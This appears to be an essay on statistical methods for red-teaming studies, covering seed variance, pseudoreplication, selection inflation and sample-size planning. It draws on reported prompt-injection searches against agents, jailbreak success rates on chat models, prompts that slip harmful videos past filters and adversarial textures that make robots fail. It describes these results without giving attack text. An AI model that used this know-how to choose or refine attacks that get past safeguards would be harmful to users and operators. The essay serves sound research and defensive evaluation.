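In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) searched for planted instructions that would hijack an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. It uses a rule to decide when two situations are the same, so that it doesn't store duplicates. One version of the search compared only the names of the tools the agent had used. The other also compared the tools' inputs and outputs and the user's recent messages. The researchers ran each version once with each of five seeds and counted findings, meaning episodes that set off an automatic detector.

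| Seed | Tool names only | Full comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

On seed 42 alone, the full comparison produces eight times as many findings as the other version. Averaged over five seeds, it produces about two and a half times as many, but all of that advantage comes from seed 42, since both versions average exactly 1.75 findings over the other four. The mean difference over all five seeds is 2.8 findings per seed in favour of the full comparison, with a 95% t interval from about −5 to 11. That interval is doubtful because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, which is hard to square with one extreme value among five.

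Bhatt and colleagues rightly conclude that single-seed comparisons are unreliable, but some of their figures need correcting. They write that single-seed results deviate by up to eight times from the five-seed mean, but their example, 16 against 4.6, is a factor of 3.5. The factor of eight comes from comparing 16 with 2, the results of the two versions under the same seed. They also give a standard deviation of 6.0 for the full comparison, which should be 6.5.

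They also observe that the average seemed to settle after three or four seeds, but they tried only one order of the seeds. In that order, which starts with seed 42, the running average for the full comparison is 16, 8, 5.7, 5.3 and 4.6. If seed 42 were moved to the end, it would be 0, 0.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 4.6. A team that stopped after four seeds in the second order would have thought the average had settled at 1.8, less than half its five-seed value.

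The seed may not have caused the 16 findings. The agent's model ran at temperature 0.7, so its replies would probably have differed in a second run with seed 42. Each version ran only once per seed, so these numbers combine V_seed and V_run, and separating them would require repeated runs.

Findings also differ from successful attacks, which required evidence that the agent read a planted instruction and immediately took a dangerous action that worked. The researchers estimate that 70% to 90% of findings were false positives. Elsewhere in the paper, a run with seed 42 and the same full comparison and time limit has 16 findings and no verified attacks. That run is also the baseline for the claim that a reward for promising behaviour reduced findings by 94%, from 16 to 1. A result of 1 would hardly have stood out compared with a typical seed.

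### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating correlated runs as independent observations is called pseudoreplication. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) traces the term to a 1984 paper by Hurlbert on field experiments in ecology. Suppose a researcher fertilizes one field, leaves another alone and measures 50 plants in each. The study has 100 plants but only one field per treatment, so a difference in soil between the fields would look just like an effect of the fertilizer.

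In *The Fly That Stopped*, Moutesidis (2026) describes his pilot test of whether a new rule for choosing an automated security scanner's next action would make the scanner repeat itself less often. He compared the new rule with the old one on four practice targets, with three seeds each, for 12 pairs of runs. The new rule did better in nine pairs and tied in the other three. If those nine pairs were independent and there were no real difference between the rules, the chance of the new rule doing better in all nine would be (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002.

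On three of the four targets, however, the results were identical under every seed, so running more seeds there added no evidence. If each target counts once, three remain after excluding the tie, and the p-value is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The scanner did the same thing nine times, but the evidence was only about as strong as three coin tosses. Moutesidis reports both p-values, along with an intermediate one of 0.031, and used the target as the unit in his later tests.

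Corll's example concerns attacks that spread a malicious instruction over many small steps so that no single step looks suspicious to a detector. He found only three suitable tasks for his main test. Running four models on each would have given 12 attacked runs, but Corll counts only three observations because all four runs of a task have the same structure and the same kind of planted instruction. With six harmless runs for comparison, the smallest p-value a rank test could give is 1 in 84, or 0.012, and only if every attacked task scored higher than every harmless run. Counting 12 attacked runs would have lowered that minimum to 1 in 18,564. Corll reports his result as a description of a few cases, doesn't claim statistical significance, and argues that adding models couldn't fix the shortage of tasks.

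The replicate unit is whatever a team must sample again to get another independent observation, and it depends on the claim. Suppose the team in the invented pilot tests 100 new states instead of ten, and the attack turns successes into failures in 50 of them. For this checkpoint and this attack, the exact interval narrows from 19–81% to 40–60%. If the team instead claims that its search usually finds an attack this good, the unit is a search, and the team has run only one. One success in one search gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%, whether the team tests ten states or 100.

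## Why do the best pilot results shrink when repeated?

The team in the invented pilot tested one attack. Many teams try several and report only the highest score. A high score usually reflects both a good attack and good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next test, so the reported score usually overstates how well the attack works. This is called selection inflation, and it happens even if every run is sound and every label is correct.

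### Twenty weak attacks

Suppose a team screens 20 attacks, each of which works 10% of the time, and gives each one two independent runs. The chance of at least one success in the 40 runs is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%. Each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in both its runs, so the chance that at least one attack does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

If the team instead picks one attack in advance and runs it twice, a 10% success rate gives it a 19% chance of at least one success and a 1% chance of two. Two successes would then be good evidence that the attack works more than 10% of the time. Two successes from the best of 20 attacks are weak evidence, because almost one in five such screens would produce them by luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the team reports how many attacks it tried.

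| Runs per attack | Average score of one attack fixed in advance | Average score of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 2 | 10% | 58% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 10% | 19% |

Extra runs reduce the inflation slowly. Even with 50 runs per attack (1,000 in total), the best score averages almost twice the true rate.

Screening is still useful when some attacks are better than others. If two of the 20 attacks work half the time and the other 18 work 10% of the time, an attack chosen at random has an average success rate of 14%. An attack that succeeds in both its runs has a 74% chance of being one of the two good ones. Its expected success rate in new runs is 39%, which is much better than 14% but far below the 100% it scored in the pilot.

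The invented pilot's result would also be weaker evidence if its attack had been the best of 20. An attack that breaks 20% of states has only a 3% chance of breaking five or more out of ten. If 20 such attacks are each tested on their own ten states, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them breaks five or more.

### A search that scored its own lucky draws

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, measured selection inflation in tests of text-to-video generators. They counted a success when a harmful video got past a safety filter. For each target, an automated search tried 13 wordings and kept the best. In an early version, the researchers scored each wording on one seed and reported the winner's result on that same seed. They later tested the chosen wordings on four seeds the search had never used.

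| Test | Wording chosen by the search | Unmodified request |
|---|---|---|
| Search's own seed, 60 targets | 46.7% | 11.7% |
| Average per clip on four held-out seeds, 123 targets | 7.5% | 5.3% |

Selection can't explain the whole fall from 46.7% to 7.5%, because the success rate of the unmodified request, which involved no selection, also fell by more than half. That second fall could be due to chance or a difference in targets, since the second test covered more targets and 11.7% of 60 targets is only seven successes. The search also changed between the tests, with the later version averaging each candidate's score over two seeds.

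The search's advantage over the unmodified request is a better guide, and it shrank from 35 percentage points to about two. If a target counts as broken when any of its four held-out clips succeeded, the search broke 21.1% of targets and the unmodified request broke 13.8%. The search alone broke 18 targets, and the unmodified request alone broke nine (McNemar's test, p = 0.12). The later result leaves open whether the search helped at all, though the early one looked like a large improvement in the attack.

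Cao and colleagues use the formula for at least one success in several independent attempts to show how high luck can push the score. With K candidates, each with a chance p of succeeding on the search's seed, the chance of an apparent success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 7.5%, this is 37% for six candidates and 64% for 13. The search had 13 candidates, but the reported 46.7% lies between the two figures.

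A likely reason is that some targets were easier than others. The search's held-out success rate was 16.3% per clip on one category of target and 1.1% on the other. Applying the formula to each category with K = 13, and weighting the two results as in the later test, gives about 46%. The close match is partly luck, since the early test may have had a different mix of targets.

The higher rate applies to an attacker who can generate 13 clips and keep any that gets through, but someone who uses the winning wording only once should expect a success rate of about 7.5%.

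Unlike an acting policy, a video generator makes one clip from one request, and its output doesn't affect its next input. The formula still applies to robots and software agents because it depends only on the number of candidates and each one's chance of success. In tests of these policies, the luck may come from the initial state, the sampling of outputs or a judge's mistake. The size of the fall doesn't transfer from the video results, where two seeds disagreed on 32% of the targets. If a policy's outcomes varied less, its best pilot result would owe less to luck and would fall less when repeated.

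Repeating the winning test under the same conditions may not reveal that its score was inflated. When Cao and colleagues regenerated 12 clips with their original seeds, the filter scores matched to four decimal places. Rerunning the early search's winners on their selection seed would presumably have given 46.7% again. An attack on a robot policy with near-deterministic decoding would likewise score about the same on a rerun, so the score falls only when the team tests new states or seeds.

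### Reporting only significant results

A team can also inflate a result while testing a single attack, by reporting it only if it is statistically significant. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) explains why this exaggerates effects in tests with low power, meaning a small chance of detecting the true effect. An estimate usually has to be at least about two standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect is much smaller than that, an estimate can reach the threshold only by luck, and every estimate that does overstates the size of the effect. Some also have the wrong sign, because chance can produce a large enough estimate in the opposite direction.

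The table applies their formulas to an attack test with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A test with 50 clean and 50 attacked rollouts, all from different states, has roughly that standard error when about half succeed. An observed change must be at least 19.6 points to be significant.

| True drop in success rate | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign |
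|---|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 80% | 32 points | almost none |
| 20 points | 52% | 28 points | almost none |
| 10 points | 17% | 25 points | 1% |
| 5 points | 8% | 24 points | 9% |
| 2 points | 5% | 23 points | 28% |

Significant results average 23 to 28 points whether the true drop is 2 points or 20, so a reader who sees only those results can learn almost nothing about the size of the true drop.

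Gelman and Carlin examine a survey that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Based on other research on elections, they considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. Under that assumption, the study had a 6% chance of a significant result. Such a result would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would overstate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average. In general, they find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power (the chance of a significant result) is below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10%.

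Very small pilots are an extreme case. With ten matched pairs, McNemar's test can give a significant result only if at least six pairs change in the same direction, so the smallest significant drop in success rate is 60 percentage points. An attack that turns 30% of states from success to failure, and none the other way, would reach significance in about 5% of such pilots, and those pilots would all report at least double the true effect.

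This smallest detectable result is called the critical effect size. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens et al. (2026) prefer it, or an estimate corrected for the selection, to the exaggeration factor that Gelman and Carlin calculate. The critical effect size is more practical for attack pilots because it depends only on the number of runs and the test. The exaggeration factor requires a guess at the true effect, and nobody has a good guess for a new attack.

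Gelman replied to an earlier round of this criticism in a comment that Lakens (2025) published below his post, *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. Gelman said that the calculations were meant for understanding selection on statistical significance, and that he seldom uses them in his applied work because he rarely selects results that way. The dispute is about which calculation researchers should use, and neither side doubts that selecting significant results from small tests inflates those results.

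### A failure that didn't hold up

A striking failure can also look smaller when the test is repeated. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use agent, a model that operates websites by clicking and typing, to correct specific mistakes, with no attacker involved. An earlier draft reported that training could not teach the agent to click a particular filter on a job site, based on 0 successes in 14 trials across four training attempts.

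Sahu and Pandey then trained the agent five times by the same method with different seeds. On new examples, the five versions made the correct click 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time, an average of 53%. They withdrew the claim, which they call their most distinctive one. In a set of ten training runs, three scored below 10%, so a team that trained the agent only once would have had about a 30% chance of seeing it fail almost completely.

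In another of their single-seed experiments, success rose from 47% to 82% as they increased the number of training examples from 4 to 16. When they repeated the experiment with three seeds, the average success rates at successive training-set sizes were 44%, 25% and 40%, so the original upward trend was an accident of one seed.

Sahu and Pandey also calculated how often a single run would get the direction of an improvement wrong. They took a gain of 7.7 percentage points, which another group had published for a different agent, and combined it with the variation between their own least stable training runs. With that much variation, a single-run comparison would show a loss 33% to 44% of the time. Even if the true gain were 20 points, it would show a loss 25% to 34% of the time. Between-seed variance therefore matters even to a team that only wants to know whether a change helped. The published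 gain may still be correct, since the other group's agent may have been much more stable.

### Reporting the spread beside the best result

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, want papers to list every setting tested and its success rate. They also propose two summary measures:

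- **Variant Sensitivity Measure:** the best success rate minus the average over all tested settings, divided by the best. A value near 0 means that all the settings perform alike, and a value near 1 means that the best is far above the average.
- **Union Coverage:** the share of test prompts on which at least one setting succeeds.

One study tested two attacks on chat models with 100 harmful requests. The first attack puts the request into code and had 36 combinations of settings. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best combination succeeded on 81% of requests, while the average across combinations was 15.9%. The average was therefore 80% lower than the best result (a sensitivity of 0.80). Every request succeeded under at least one combination. The second attack rewrites the request over several rounds and had nine combinations. Against the same model, the best succeeded on 69% of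 requests and the average was 39.7%, and 88% of requests succeeded under at least one combination.

Luck explains at most part of the gap between 81% and 15.9%. A success rate near 80% measured on 100 requests has a standard error of about 4 points, and a neighbouring combination scored 80%. Most of the 36 combinations didn't work, so the attack depended heavily on its settings. A full list of results is still a good defence against selection inflation, because readers can see how many chances the researchers had to get lucky.

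Both measures have weaknesses. The sensitivity depends on which settings the researchers test. Six of the 36 combinations shared the strongest value of one setting, and their success rates ranged from 49% to 81%. If the researchers had tested only those six, the average would have been 66% and the sensitivity 0.19. A team could lower the sensitivity by leaving out settings it expected to fail, or raise it by adding useless ones.

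Union Coverage can also rise by luck, for the same reason as the score of the video search. If the model samples its answers at random, 36 attempts with the best setting would also succeed on more requests than one attempt. To show that different settings break different requests, researchers should compare the union with the same number of repeats of the best setting. Judge errors also add up across settings. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, its mistakes alone would put about half of all requests into a union of 36 settings.

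Maple and colleagues agree that papers should report the success rate at the attacker's best setting, but want the other figures beside it. The best rate is the one that matters if the attacker knows the best setting in advance. An attacker who has to find that setting on a new target will make many failed attempts first, and the average success rate gives some idea of how many.

### Testing the winner on new states

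To correct for selection inflation, the team freezes the chosen attack, its settings and the rule for counting a success. It then scores the attack on held-out seeds and states, meaning ones the team didn't use to build, tune or choose the attack. The team reports this new score instead of the one from the screen. A larger study planned around the screen's score would probably be too small.

For example, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-Attack*, place a natural-looking texture in a robot's view to make it fail its task. For each combination of attack method, robot policy and task set, they compared four candidate textures. Each candidate got ten rollouts, one for each of ten tasks, all from initial state 20. They then tested the best candidate, unchanged, on the same tasks from initial states 30, 31 and 32, for 30 new rollouts.

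Testing on new states matters even with only four candidates. If all four had a true success rate of 50%, the top scorer would average 66% over its ten selection rollouts but 50% at states 30 to 32.

Across two policies and four sets of tasks, the chosen textures made the robot fail in 57.9% of the cases it completed in the clean run. The best competing attack reached 44.7% and random natural textures 19.7%. Xia and colleagues gave every method the same number of candidates and selection rollouts, so their own attack didn't have more chances to score well by luck at this stage.

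Their main test used new states but familiar tasks. In a separate experiment on one of the policies, π0.5, the researchers chose textures on five tasks and tested them on the other five. The attack's average success rate was 34.7%, compared with 45.6% against the same policy in the main test. Its lead over the best competing attack shrank from 16 percentage points to 5. The unfamiliar tasks may have been harder to disrupt. Part of the change could also be chance, because each method had at most 60 test rollouts. Even so, 34.7% is the better guide to how the attack performs on a new task.

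The cases the team holds out therefore have to match its claim, just as the replicate unit does. They also have to be fully independent. When Sahu and Pandey drew several training sets from one batch of data, the results had a standard deviation of 18 points, and none of 24 runs failed badly. When they used a fresh batch for each run, the standard deviation was 36 points, and three of ten runs failed.

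Held-out testing also can't correct a poor choice. If the best attack did badly in the screen by chance and was dropped, the new runs will give an unbiased score for a worse attack. That score will still be imprecise if there are only a few new runs.

The held-out states also stop being a fair test if the team uses them to choose between versions of the attack. If the team keeps adjusting the attack after disappointing scores and retesting it on the same states, after ten rounds the best score is again the best of ten. The team then needs new states to find out how good the attack is.

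## How should the confirmation study be planned?

A confirmation study tests a frozen attack on fresh seeds and states, with its size and analysis fixed in advance. Most of the planning must happen before the first run, because choices made after seeing results reintroduce selection inflation. The team from the invented pilot tested one attack on ten states and saw success fall by 50 percentage points. It now wants to know whether the attack is serious enough to defend against.

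### The claim and its replicate unit

The team begins by writing its claim in one sentence that names the policy, the attack, the outcome and the population of cases. Small changes to this sentence can change the whole study:

| Claim | Replicate unit |
|---|---|
| This attack lowers this checkpoint's success rate on the task's usual states | A state |
| Attacks from this search lower this checkpoint's success rate | A search with a new seed |
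| Policies trained by this recipe are vulnerable to such attacks | A training run with a new seed |

### Freezing the attack and the success rule

For a claim about one attack, the team saves the exact altered input and the versions of the policy and test software. For a claim about the search, it freezes the search program, its computing budget and the rule for choosing the final attack. The team then runs the search with new seeds and tests the attack each one produces, even if it looks unpromising.

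The team also has to decide what counts as a success before it watches the recordings, because otherwise it could pick the criterion that gives the result it wants. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, found that 98 stated a success criterion, no two of them the same. One paper required the robot to hold an object above the table for 20 seconds, and another for half a second. An attack that weakens the grip might have a large effect under the 20-second rule and none under the half-second rule.

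A team can use a score for partial progress as its main outcome, instead of success or failure, if it writes the scoring rules while planning the study. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, found that such scores distinguished between policies in fewer runs than success alone.

### The smallest effect of interest

The smallest effect of interest depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. Suppose a defence would slow the robot down, and its owner would accept that only to prevent a drop of at least 20 percentage points in the success rate. The policy has succeeded in 80% of its many ordinary tests, which is a better guide to its clean success rate than the pilot's nine out of ten. The study therefore needs a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%.

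A confirmation study sized for the pilot's 50-point drop could easily miss a smaller one. It would need only 14 pairs by the formula for matched runs given below. With 14 pairs, the exact McNemar test would detect a true 50-point drop about 79% of the time if the attack turned no failures into successes. If the attack turned 25% of states into failures and 5% into successes, the drop would be 20 points, and the test would detect it only about 7% of the time.

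### What the pilot may supply

Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues (2006) warn medical researchers about using a pilot's effect estimate to choose the sample size of a larger study in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations for Study Proposals*. If the pilot underestimates the effect, researchers are likely to abandon a study worth doing. If it overestimates the effect, they are likely to run a study that is too small. Leon, Davis and Kraemer (2011) argue in *The Role and Interpretation of Pilot Studies in Clinical Research* that pilots should test feasibility, such as whether researchers can recruit patients and carry out the planned measurements.

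Others use a pilot to estimate how much results vary, but allow for error in that estimate. Browne (1995), in *On the Use of a Pilot Sample for Sample Size Determination*, suggests calculating the sample size from an upper confidence limit on the variance instead of the observed variance. With an 80% limit and normally distributed results, this multiplies the required sample size by about 1.4 after a pilot of 20 seeds, 2.4 after five seeds and 16 after two.

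*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows what can happen without such a margin in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error. In one calculation, a comparison of two algorithms needs 17 seeds each to have 80% power. If researchers ran a pilot with five seeds per algorithm and underestimated both standard deviations by 40%, they would choose only seven seeds each for the full study, and its real power would be just under 50%. A pooled estimate that low would occur in about 6% of such pilots. Colas and colleagues recommend using at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the spread, and making the full study larger than the calculated minimum.

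Their own worked example nevertheless takes the target effect from a pilot. Five seeds for each of two algorithms gave a difference of 1,382 reward points, and they calculated from this that ten seeds each would be enough. The ten-seed comparison then gave a difference of 1,633 and a clear result. The pilot's estimate happened to be low, but nobody could have known that when choosing the number of seeds.

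For an attack study, the pilot can safely supply four things:

- **Cost.** Twenty rollouts show how long a run takes and how much work each reset involves.
- **Crash rate.** If 5% of runs crash and a crash spoils the whole pair, the team needs 64 pairs to end up with 57. One crash in 20 runs is compatible with any rate from 0.1% to 25%, so the schedule needs slack.
- **Noise floor.** Clean repeats give a first idea of how many outcomes will change by chance.
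- **Labelling faults.** *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that five of 200 simulated scenarios register a success about 0.3 seconds after the start, before the robot has meaningfully acted. A policy that did nothing would score 2.5%. The researchers excluded every completion under one second, which left 195 scenarios, and confirmed each claimed success on the recording.

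### A pilot kept only for its defects

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a pilot whose main result did not hold up under review. Moutesidis was testing an agent that looks for security holes in a practice website. One version had every control switched on, and four others each had one control missing. One of these controls was a second model that checks the findings before they go into the report. He ran each version three times. Every run of the full version scored higher than every run without the checker, and his first write-up called the comparison "clean".

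A review, which a language model carried out, found several problems:

- With three runs per version, two identical versions will separate completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Five versions make ten pairs, so chance alone would produce about one such separation.
- The scoring program was a set of keyword rules tuned on the titles of the findings from these same 15 runs.
- A change in how the evidence was packaged for the scorer moved the full version from the worst score to the best.
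- One version's instructions told the agent that it was part of a controlled experiment.
- The three runs of each version shared stored information, so they weren't independent.

Moutesidis dropped the pilot's estimates and used its defects as a list of things to fix. In the next study, he compared only two versions, with and without the checking stage, and ran each ten times. Every run started in a fresh copy of the website with no memory of earlier runs. The service that ran the model offered no sampling seed, so he counted each fresh run as one replicate.

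The checking stage removed a median of two findings per run from the report, compared with none when it was switched off (p = 0.00003). The median share of reported findings that were genuine was 47% with the stage and 35% without it (p = 0.0087). The count of removed findings is more reliable than these shares because it comes directly from the logs. The shares depend on the verdicts of a model from the same family as the agent, and the human check that Moutesidis had planned had not yet been done.

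### Controls and the order of runs

The confirmation study should keep the controls that made the pilot's results interpretable: a clean run from every state, a random change of the same size as the attack, and clean repeats from some of the states. The plan should state what each control is for. If the claim is that the attack's design matters, the main comparison is between the attack and the random change. That difference may be much smaller than the difference between attacked and clean runs, so it needs its own sample-size calculation.

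The order of the runs also matters. Moutesidis randomized the order of his 20 runs before starting, so a change in the hosted model halfway through would have affected both versions about equally.

### How many runs?

For unpaired runs, in which the clean and attacked rollouts start from different states, the standard formula is

n per arm = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

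An arm is one side of the comparison. The clean success rate is p₁, the rate under attack is p₂, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives 81.2, so the team needs 82 runs per arm, or 164 in total. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, needs about 91 per arm.

Matched runs usually need fewer. Write δ for the drop and ψ for the share of discordant pairs. Then

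number of pairs = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The team can use the noise floor to choose ψ. If one of the ten clean repeats in the pilot ended differently, a rate of 10%, about 5% of pairs should go from failure to success by chance. For a net drop of 20 points, 25% must go from success to failure, so 30% of pairs are discordant. The formula gives 56.4, so the team needs 57 pairs, or 114 rollouts. The exact form of the McNemar test has about 77% power with 57 pairs, so a team that plans to use it should add a few more.

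One change in ten repeats is a very rough estimate, and the number of pairs needed depends heavily on ψ. If 20% of pairs are discordant, all in the same direction, 37 pairs are enough. If 40% are discordant, the team needs 77. If the two runs in a pair are no more alike than runs from different states, 44% are discordant and the team needs 84 pairs, so matching doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

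The table changes one other assumption at a time. In every row, 5% of pairs go from failure to success.

| Assumption | Unpaired runs per arm | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls from 80% to 60% | 82 | 57 |
| It falls only to 70% | 294 | 155 |
| It falls to 50% | 39 | 33 |
| 90% power instead of 80% | 109 | 75 |
| 1% significance instead of 5% | 122 | 85 |

Halving the drop to be detected more than triples the number of unpaired runs needed. A team that can't run 155 pairs should say before the study that it can't reliably detect a 10-point drop.

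These sample sizes are meant for detecting an effect, and estimating its size precisely takes far more runs. With 57 pairs, an observed drop of 20 points has a 95% interval of about 13 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points either way would take about 400 pairs. A significant result also doesn't show that the drop is at least 20 points, because with 57 pairs any observed drop above about 14 points is significant.

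A team can also treat the calculated size as an upper limit and use a test that lets it stop early under rules fixed in advance. In the experiments in *Beyond Binary Success*, such tests took up to 70% fewer runs than a fixed-size test.

### From pairs to seeds

The 57 pairs are enough for a claim about one attack, if every pair uses a new state. For a claim about the search, the team has to multiply the number of pairs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of states per seed and ρ is the correlation between the drops within a seed. With ten states per seed and a correlation of 0.1,

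57 × (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 108.3 pairs, or 11 seeds with ten states each

That calculation uses a normal approximation, which is a little optimistic for so few seeds. If the team averages the drop within each seed and applies a t test to the 11 averages, the power is about 77%. A twelfth seed raises it to about 81%.

The pilot used only one search, so the team can't estimate ρ from it. Cowling's tests of trained robot policies implied values from 0.03 to 0.22 for training seeds, which gives some idea of the range. With ten states per seed, the team would need 8 seeds if ρ is 0.03 and 17 if it is 0.22. If ρ is 0.1, the team would need at least 57 × 0.1 = 5.7 seeds however many states it tests per seed, so five would be too few.

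The best number of states per seed depends on prices. Suppose each new seed costs c_seed (the search itself), and each matched pair costs c_pair. With S seeds and m pairs per seed,

total cost = S × (c_seed + m × c_pair)

variance = (V_between + V_within / m) / S

For a fixed budget, the best m is the one that makes the product of these two expressions as small as possible. S cancels out of the product, and only two of the terms that remain depend on m:

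m × c_pair × V_between + c_seed × V_within / m

The first term grows with m and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, so

m = √((c_seed / c_pair) × (V_within / V_between))

A team should therefore run more states per seed when searches are expensive, and fewer when the seeds differ a lot.

Suppose a search takes two hours on one processor and a matched pair of simulated rollouts takes three minutes, so a search takes 40 times as long as a pair. At a correlation of 0.1, V_within is nine times V_between, so m = √(40 × 9), or about 19. The plans below all give roughly the required precision before the t-test adjustment.

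| Plan | Matched pairs | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 57 searches, 1 pair each | 57 | 117 hours |
| 11 searches, 10 pairs each | 110 | 27.5 hours |
| 9 searches, 19 pairs each | 171 | 26.6 hours |
| 7 searches, 50 pairs each | 350 | 31.5 hours |

The study needs about the same total budget with anywhere from 10 to 50 pairs per search, so a rough guess at the correlation is enough to choose the number of pairs. If the true correlation were 0.03 or 0.3, a plan with 19 pairs per search would need a budget at most about 10% larger than the best plan's. The correlation has a much larger effect on the number of searches needed.

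### How many seeds do other researchers recommend?

Most advice about how many seeds to use comes from reinforcement learning, where a seed usually means a complete training run. In one example, Colas and colleagues compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds in each group, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031).

In a second paper, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) used simulations to measure the power of several statistical tests. They express a difference as a relative effect, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation between seeds.

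| Relative effect | Recommended seeds per algorithm | Seeds a t test needs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 100 | 64 |
| 1 | about 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 5 to 10 | 6 |

The right-hand column uses the standard calculation for normally distributed results. The recommendation of 100 seeds is higher because the simulations covered only 50 seeds, with 69% power, and 100 seeds, with 94% power, with no sizes in between.

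Colas and colleagues also ran two real algorithms 192 times each and found a relative effect of 0.93 between their means. They say 10 to 15 seeds would be enough to detect it. That looks too low, because in their simulations with normally distributed results, 10 seeds gave only 55% power for a slightly larger effect. About 20 seeds would be safer.

A calculation for language models gives almost the same result as the table above. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models further after their initial training, Verma (2026) reports that scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 points. At that spread, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 training runs per configuration, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. A 5-point gain is a relative effect of 1, for which the table gives 17 runs because it includes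 a small-sample correction.

Verma warns that the standard deviation in the formula must be the spread between independent training runs, not the variation between checkpoints of a single run or the sampling error of the test set. One caption in the book wrongly describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, when the table it belongs to requires 16. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, the test they recommend detected an effect of that relative size less than 12% of the time with three seeds.

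Reducing the spread in results across seeds can help more than adding seeds. One of Verma's set-ups stored the model's weights in a 4-bit format and had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which reduced the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 6. In an attack study, though, a model with 4-bit weights is a different policy, so a result for it may not hold for the original.

Papers on robots often use "seed" or "trial" to mean something other than a training run. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a video model, used three training seeds in simulation and one on real robots, and typically tested each policy in 20 or 10 episodes. In *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026), the seed changes the initial conditions, such as where the objects are, and each condition gets 300 rollouts. Those rollouts don't show how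 the results would differ in a second training run.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test bed, runs ten episodes per task, which gives a margin of error of about 30 points either way when half succeed. It recommends at least 100 episodes for drawing conclusions about single tasks or distinguishing policies less than 10 points apart. A hundred episodes are too few for that comparison. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) estimate that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, before any allowance for clustering or multiple comparisons. With 100 trials per policy, the power would be about 32%.

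| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Colas and colleagues | About 20 per algorithm, for a relative effect of 1 | Training runs |
| Verma | 16 per configuration, for 5 points | Training runs |
| *SOLE-R1* | 3 in simulation, 1 on real robots | Training runs |
| *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* | 300 per condition | Rollouts with varied starts |
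| *RoboLab* | At least 100 per task | Rollouts of one policy |
| Gao and colleagues | About 356 per policy, for 60% against 70% | Rollouts of one policy |

A team planning an attack study needs to check what each of these numbers counts before using it. For example, running one attack from 20 initial states does not meet a recommendation for 20 seeds, because seeds and initial states are different units.

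### Several attacks or policies at once

If a team tests four useless attacks at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four attacks, each p-value would have to be below 0.0125.

Holm's method gives the same protection and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first one that is too large. With invented p-values:

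| Attack | p | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| B | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| C | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes |
| D | 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

Only attack A would have passed a Bonferroni correction. Moutesidis used Holm's method in a third study, which had two main hypotheses. The smaller p-value doubled from 0.002 to 0.004 and stayed significant, while the other, at 0.72, was far from significant.

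The sample size calculation has to include the correction. At a level of 0.0125, the example needs 81 matched pairs per attack instead of 57. That makes 405 rollouts if all four attacks share one clean run per state, or 648 if each attack has its own. If they share, one unlucky clean run affects all four comparisons, but both corrections remain valid when tests are related in this way. The same arithmetic applies to one attack on four policies, except that each policy needs its own clean runs.

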